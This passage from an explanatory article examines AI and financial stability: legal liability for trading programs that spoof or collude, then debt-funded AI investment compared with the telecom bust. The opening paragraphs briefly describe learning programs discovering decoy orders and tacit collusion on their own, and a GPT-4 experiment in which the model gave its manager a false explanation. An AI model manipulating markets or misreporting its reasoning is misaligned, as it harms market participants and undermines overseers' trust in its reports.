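Michael Coscia, the first person a US jury convicted of this crime, used a program. In 2011 it placed large futures orders and cancelled them within a fraction of a second, making him about $1.4 million. The programmer who wrote it testified that Coscia had asked for orders that would act "like a decoy". If Coscia had only told a learning program to maximize profit, and it had learned to use decoys by itself, prosecutors would have had no such request to present to the jury.

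The firm could still be liable. Some US rules against manipulation also cover recklessness, and a firm that saw its program spoofing in tests and used it anyway would have a weak defense. A language model may also leave a written account of its reasoning, but that account is no more reliable than its explanation for refusing a loan. In the GPT-4 experiment, the model gave its manager a false explanation.

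European law is easier to apply to trading programs. Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, an order can count as manipulation if it is likely to give a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price. A regulator can therefore fine a firm without proving that the program or any person intended to mislead.

Collusion between AI traders is harder to prosecute because the main US law against collusion, the Sherman Act, requires an agreement. When the Justice Department accused Nasdaq dealers in 1996 of keeping their trading margins high, its evidence included recorded phone calls. If two programs learned to trade less aggressively just by watching prices, there would be no agreement and no calls to use as evidence.

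Brunnermeier suggests making firms liable for the outcome and putting the burden of proof on them, but it is hard to know what the outcome should have been. In the earlier example, a regulator would have to show that the price should have reached $106.67 instead of $105, without knowing that the share was worth $110. Firms that were merely cautious could be held liable for collusion that never happened.

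He also proposes changes to the market, such as collecting orders and executing them together at random times, and publishing less detailed data. These would make it harder for programs to detect who had competed and punish them quickly. Goldstein's results suggest that making prices harder to read would weaken collusion that depends on retaliation. But programs in noisy markets also colluded, because unlucky results had trained them to trade cautiously. A regulator would want to test such a change on learning programs before imposing it on an exchange.

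## Could debt-funded AI investment set off a financial crisis?

Barr's warning about AI investment would hold even if every AI agent and trading program worked perfectly. Companies are borrowing heavily to build data centers, and those investments will lose money if customers don't pay enough to use them. Barr worried less about these direct losses than about what could follow if indebted investors had to sell other assets quickly.

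On the evidence so far, a fall in share prices and a weaker economy are more likely than a banking crisis. But borrowing for AI investment is growing quickly, and supervisors know relatively little about the lenders who hold the riskiest debt.

### How the telecom boom ended

In 1996 Congress opened US telephone markets to more competition, and new companies raced to lay fiber-optic cable. Many expected internet traffic to double every few months. It roughly doubled every year, which was far too slow to fill the cables.

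Alan Greenspan, then Fed chairman, said in November 2002 that telecom companies worldwide had borrowed over $1 trillion between 1998 and 2001. The money helped pay for tens of millions of miles of fiber in the United States and for mobile phone licenses in Europe. By some estimates, less than 5% of the US fiber was carrying traffic when the boom ended.

Global Crossing, which had laid undersea cables, went bankrupt in January 2002 owing about $12 billion. WorldCom followed in July, with about $41 billion of debt and a huge accounting fraud. It was the largest US bankruptcy up to that time. WorldCom's bondholders got back about 36 cents on the dollar, and its shareholders got nothing. *Wall Street's AI Borrowing Binge Looks Like the Telecom Boom* (Thoelcke, 2026) also notes that the lenders collected first. Equipment makers lost money too, because they had lent customers the money to buy their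 equipment. Lucent alone had promised about $8 billion of such loans.

The Nasdaq share index fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, and the United States had an eight-month recession, but the banking system kept working. About 25 US banks, most of them small, failed from 2000 through 2003, compared with 465 from 2008 through 2012.

Greenspan said lenders had considered telecom loans prudent because a borrower that ran short could sell more of its highly valued shares to repay the bank. That protection disappeared when share prices collapsed. He thought the banks had survived partly because they had passed much of the risk to others, for example through credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. But passing on risk makes the financial system safer only if the firms that take it on can bear the losses. In 2008 similar contracts helped spread the losses on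 mortgages, because some of the firms that had taken on the risk couldn't afford to pay.

### What Barr compared

Fed staff compared large cloud companies' spending and borrowing since 2020 with that of telecom companies from 1995 on. Barr said the cloud companies had not yet passed the telecom totals, according to EconoTimes. 樊 reports that the pace of investment could soon overtake that of the telecom cycle, but that strong cash flow had reduced the cloud companies' need to borrow, at least until 2026.

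These totals show the size of the boom but don't measure its fragility well, because the Fed's comparison covers only the big cloud companies. Microsoft, for example, could lose a great deal on data centers and still repay its debts. The comparison leaves out data center developers and young AI companies with little income of their own, which are the closest equivalents to Global Crossing today.

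Barr also gave reasons for calm, saying that debt still played a limited part in the boom and that the largest banks had strong capital to absorb losses. But he thought disappointing returns could slow the economy even without a crisis, as companies invested less and households spent less.

### Who is lending

Companies issued over $680 billion of debt to fund AI computing in 2026 up to October, about five times the total for all of 2023. Such borrowing made up about 31% of the bonds and other debt issued by financially strong companies outside finance, up from less than 6% in 2023, according to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Someone who owns an ordinary fund of safe corporate bonds is therefore probably helping to finance AI computing, perhaps without knowing it.

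| Who provides the money | What they hold | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Investors in public debt | Mostly bonds of large technology companies | Over $1.1 trillion |
| Largest US banks | Exposure to technology companies, developers, private credit funds and utilities | Close to $1 trillion |
| High-yield bond funds, life insurers, private credit funds | The riskier debt | No reliable total |
| Cloud and chip companies | Shares in AI developers and cloud start-ups | Over $100 billion |

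These amounts overlap, so they can't be added together. Private credit funds lend investors' money to companies. If a bank lends to one of these funds and the fund lends to a data center developer, the same dollars can appear in two rows.

Barr expected the seven largest AI companies' own debt to pass $800 billion by the end of the year, but EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports that it had already done so by mid-2026.

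The banks' $1 trillion is less alarming than it sounds because it includes loans to some of the richest companies in the world. A 10% loss would be $100 billion. In the Fed's 2025 stress test, which simulated a recession, 22 large banks lost more than $550 billion and still had more capital than the minimum. An AI bust would probably also cause losses on other loans, so this comparison somewhat understates the risk. But it suggests that AI loans alone would not bring down the largest banks.

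Less is known about the lenders in the third row. In August the economist Gomes (2026) described complexity and financial innovation as the Fed's new challenge in *The Fed doesn't know who's financing the $3 trillion AI boom*. The November report partly addressed this with a section on data center borrowing, which none of the previous five editions had. The Fed named the kinds of lender that hold the riskier debt, but said private deals made the total hard to measure.

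### How a rich company takes on a weak company's risk

The $3 trillion of obligations outside balance sheets consists of over $1 trillion in leases that have not started and over $2 trillion in guarantees and long-term contracts. The total is a maximum, and a dollar due in 15 years counts the same in it as a dollar due tomorrow. At an interest rate of 5%, $1 trillion of rent paid in equal parts over 15 years is worth about $690 billion today.

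A deal that Meta made in October 2025 shows how such obligations arise. Funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl took 80% of a company that would build a $27 billion data center in Louisiana, and investors lent most of the money. Meta agreed to rent the data center for four years, with the option to stay longer. It also guaranteed the building's value, up to a limit, so if it left after data center prices had fallen, it might have to pay the investors part of the difference.

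Chipmakers give similar guarantees, and they are most likely to have to pay out when they can least afford to. Suppose an AI start-up borrows $700 million to buy chips, and the chipmaker promises the lender that the chips will be worth at least $300 million in three years. If demand for AI collapses, the start-up defaults and the chips sell for only $100 million. The chipmaker then owes the lender $200 million when hardly anyone is buying its new chips.

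The same companies also invest in their customers, who use the money to buy chips and computing from them. Officials call this *circular financing*. The IMF found 14 such deals, involving $300 billion in shares and $650 billion in debt, according to Mark. In return, the recipients promised to spend $1.4 trillion, mostly on cloud services and chips. Even if they put all the money they received toward that spending, they would need another $450 billion and would still owe the debt.

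Barr said these investments were a fairly small part of the suppliers' balance sheets but essential to the recipients, who would eventually need to replace the money with revenue from customers. Lucent's loans to its customers worked in much the same way, and for a while they made demand for its equipment look stronger than it was.

### The ECB's warning about debt

On the day Barr spoke in Milan, the ECB's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, gave a similar warning in Frankfurt. In *Risks and resilience in the euro area financial system* (ECB, 2026), he named AI and government bond markets as the two risks that had grown most in a year. Colliander (2026) reported in *ECB varnar* that Vujčić thought the AI risk had also changed in kind, because it now involved record borrowing, opaque financing and competition with governments for investors' money as well as expensive technology shares.

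The difference between shares and debt matters because a company never has to repay its shareholders. If its shares halve in value, the shareholders lose money but the company carries on. A company that can't repay its lenders may have to close or sell its data centers, and its lenders may then be unable to pay their own debts.

Two days later, the ECB published its *Financial Stability Review* (2026), a regular survey of threats to the euro area. In the foreword, Vujčić wrote that circular financing was making "intrinsic demand hard to gauge". He judged that a fall in AI assets would do little direct harm to euro area banks, but that the banks had close links to funds and other lenders that were more exposed. The ECB also said that protections against system-wide risks were less developed for those lenders than for banks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI valuations and debt risks threaten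 financial stability* (2026).

Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026) explains that European investors have a direct stake because American technology companies now borrow in euros as well as dollars. It adds that long-term government bond yields were at their highest in two decades. If interest on the $1.1 trillion of public AI debt rose by one percentage point, borrowers would pay an extra $11 billion a year once they had refinanced all of it. Amazon or Alphabet could easily pay its share, but a start-up already losing money might not find a lender.

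Higher inflation would also make a rescue harder. The Fed cut its interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% during 2001, which helped limit the damage from the telecom bust. In November 2026 investors expected the major central banks to keep raising rates.

### Why investors might have to sell

Suppose a hedge fund buys $100 of AI shares with $60 of borrowed money and $40 of its own capital. Its assets are then 2.5 times its capital, the most its lenders allow.

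AI shares then fall by 20%. The fund's assets are now worth $80 and it still owes $60, so its capital has halved to $20. At 2.5 times capital, it can hold only $50 of assets, so it must sell $30 worth and use the money to reduce its debt to $30.

The more the fund has borrowed relative to its capital, the more it must sell after a loss. If L is the ratio of its assets to its capital, the fund must sell L − 1 dollars of assets for every dollar it loses to keep that ratio constant. With a ratio of 2.5, a loss of $20 forces it to sell $30 of assets.

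| Debt per $100 of assets | Assets ÷ capital | Capital after a 20% fall | Assets it must sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1 | $80 | $0 |
| $40 | 1.67 | $40 | $13 |
| $60 | 2.5 | $20 | $30 |
| $75 | 4 | $5 | $60 |

If many funds sell at once and push prices down by another 10%, the first fund's remaining $50 of shares are worth $45. Its capital drops to $15, and it must sell another $7.50. It may also sell other assets, such as government bonds, because nobody will give it a decent price for AI shares. In this way, losses on AI can reach investors who own no AI shares.

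Barr had this kind of selling in mind when he pointed to hedge funds' high borrowing and told banks to keep watching trading partners with large AI positions. According to 樊, the Fed's report found that the borrowing was concentrated in a small number of funds. That makes it easier to monitor, but the failure of one of these funds could do more harm.

A fund with no debt may also have to sell assets if its investors want their money back. The ECB warned that redemptions and rising debt could expose funds with too little cash. Suppose a private credit fund has $95 of data center loans and $5 in cash, and its investors ask for $12. The fund has to raise the other $7 by selling loans that hardly anyone trades.

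Many private credit funds avoid having to sell assets in a hurry by limiting withdrawals, often to about 5% of the fund each quarter. If requests exceed the limit, some investors have to wait. This gives nervous investors a reason to ask for their money early, much like depositors who expect a bank run. When the Fed wrote its report, withdrawals already exceeded new money at US business development companies, which are funds that lend mostly to smaller firms, and some were limiting withdrawals. So far this has not caused wider trouble.

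### Share offerings near a peak

A company's owners get the most for their shares when prices are high, so share offerings tend to surge near the top of a boom. Over 850 companies went public in the United States in 1999 and 2000, but only about 80 did in 2001. The ECB examined the risks of such surges in a separate study, *Financial stability risks from large IPOs, equity issuance and passive investing* (Scommegna, 2026).

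*Passive investing* means buying every share in an index, such as the S&P 500, without judging whether each is worth its price. When a huge company joins an index, funds that track the index have to buy the company's shares and may sell others to pay for them. Millions of savers can then own part of an expensive AI company without having decided to buy it.

Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares at $83 each on 19 November 2026, three days after Barr's speech, in the largest initial public offering on record. The shares rose 17% on the first day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). They fell below $83 within a week, but by 4 December they were about 45% above that price, Fortune reported.

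The offering is some evidence of a peak, since investors paid record sums for a young company and changed their minds about its value several times in two weeks. But it also made the financial system a little safer, because Anthropic never has to repay the $81 billion. If the money goes into data centers that fail, shareholders rather than lenders bear the loss. The company's value moved by hundreds of billions of dollars in those two weeks without hurting any bank.

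### Whether AI companies can pay

The strongest argument against the telecom comparison is that the main borrowers are rich. Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, made this argument in a speech in Cleveland, *AI, the Economy, and Financial Stability* (Jefferson, 2025). According to a summary by the research firm Yardeni (2026), he said AI share prices were rising at a pace like that of the dot-com boom, but AI companies had earnings and little debt.

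The point about earnings still holds a year later, but the point about debt has weakened. A Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis paper on ten large technology companies found that data center builders now invest almost as much in AI as they generate in cash flow, so they are relying more on debt, while chipmakers still pay for their own expansion (EconoTimes, *Data center builders rely more on debt, St. Louis Fed paper says*, 2026). A builder with $100 billion of cash flow and $95 billion of AI investment would have only $5 billion left for dividends and everything else.

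Demand for AI computing is also much stronger than demand for fiber was. In 2025 Microsoft, Amazon and Google all said customers wanted more AI computing than the companies could supply, whereas most telecom cables carried no traffic during the boom. But some of those customers were paying with money from the same suppliers, which is why Vujčić found demand hard to judge.

OpenAI is a useful test case because it has promised to buy so much computing. In the third quarter of 2026 it took in $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). It spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. At the end of November its annualized revenue was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months before, though the company says it is growing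 rapidly.

Tripling revenue in a year suggests real demand. A company can spend twice its revenue as long as investors cover the difference, as many telecom companies did until 2001. Two flat months are too few to show that growth has stopped. If growth did stall for a year, OpenAI would need either much lower costs or much more outside funding.

The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026) reports that the ECB also mentioned the danger of competition from cheaper AI models. If customers can get nearly the same answers for a tenth of the price, AI could benefit them greatly and still leave its builders unable to repay their loans. Telecom lenders faced the same problem when the price of sending data collapsed.

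### Chips and fiber

Buried fiber-optic cable can last for decades. After the telecom bust, other companies bought it cheaply and used it for services such as online video. WorldCom's lenders gained little from this, but the country kept a useful network.

AI chips age much faster. Cloud companies usually spread the cost of their servers over five or six years in their accounts, but a chip may lose most of its resale value sooner if a better one comes out. In the blog post *The Next Fannie Mae Is Made of GPUs*, Feeley (2026) calls chips "collateral with a short clock" and predicts that the US government will end up with the risk.

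Suppose a lender provides $70 million against $100 million of chips, and the borrower repays $14 million a year. After two years the borrower still owes $42 million. If the chips lose 30% of their value each year, they are then worth $49 million, and selling them would cover the debt. If they lose half their value each year, they are worth $25 million, and a default would leave the lender $17 million short. The loan's safety depends heavily on the chips' resale price, which nobody can know in advance.

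The short life of chips would increase lenders' losses on each failed loan, but it could also help the industry recover sooner. If companies buy too many chips, they can stop ordering, and the surplus will be out of date within a few years, whereas the spare fiber of 2001 kept prices low for much longer. Buildings and power connections, which make up a large part of a data center's cost, keep their value better than chips, provided that someone still wants a data center at that site.

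### What the economy would lose

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that building data centers has raised US GDP by about 0.3% so far, or about 0.6% together with the stock market boom. That is much less than suggested by a headline from Columbia Business School's *The data center dilemma*, which quotes the view that the United States could "be in a recession" without data centers. The effect on GDP is small partly because much of the spending goes to imported equipment, so foreign suppliers would bear part of the loss if construction stopped.

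Losing 0.6% of GDP would hurt, but it would cause a recession only if the economy was already barely growing. A stock market crash could do more harm than losing the gains so far. Economists often assume that people spend about three cents less a year for every dollar of wealth they lose. If falling share prices cost American households $10 trillion, they would spend about $300 billion less a year, or roughly 1% of GDP. That could well cause a recession like the one in 2001, even if no banks failed.

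Fed chairman Kevin Warsh said on the day of Barr's speech that staff had begun to model several futures for AI, from a growth boom to a disappointment.

### Telling a crash from a crisis

Whether people with no connection to AI can still borrow and make payments is a better test of a financial crisis than a fall in AI shares. Newspapers would probably call a 40% fall a crisis on the first day, even if borrowing and payments still worked.

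| | AI shares crash | A financial crisis starts |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowing | AI companies pay more or can't borrow | Healthy companies elsewhere can't borrow |
| Selling | Mostly AI shares and bonds | Investors also dump safe bonds to raise cash |
| Funds | Funds with AI loans limit withdrawals | Investors rush to leave funds with no AI loans |
| Banks | Profits fall | Banks stop trusting one another |

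Some common warning signs, such as the interest rates risky companies pay, are poor guides to a banking crisis. In 2002 risky US companies paid over 10 percentage points more than the government to borrow, and no such crisis followed. The gap reached about 20 points in 2008, but by then the trouble was obvious. The interest banks charge one another is a better sign. In October 2008 the extra interest on three-month loans between banks rose above 3.5 percentage points, from about 0.1 before the crisis, because banks no longer knew which of them would survive. There was no comparable rise in 2002.

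Barr said of AI financing that "it is hard to know where risk resides", and private credit is the best place to start looking. Supervisors would need to know how much private credit funds have lent to AI projects and how much of that money the funds borrowed from banks. If a fund lends $10 billion of its investors' money and loses half, the investors bear the $5 billion loss, much as WorldCom's bondholders bore theirs. If the fund borrowed $7 billion of the $10 billion from banks, the same loss wipes out the investors' $3 billion and the banks lose the other $2 billion.
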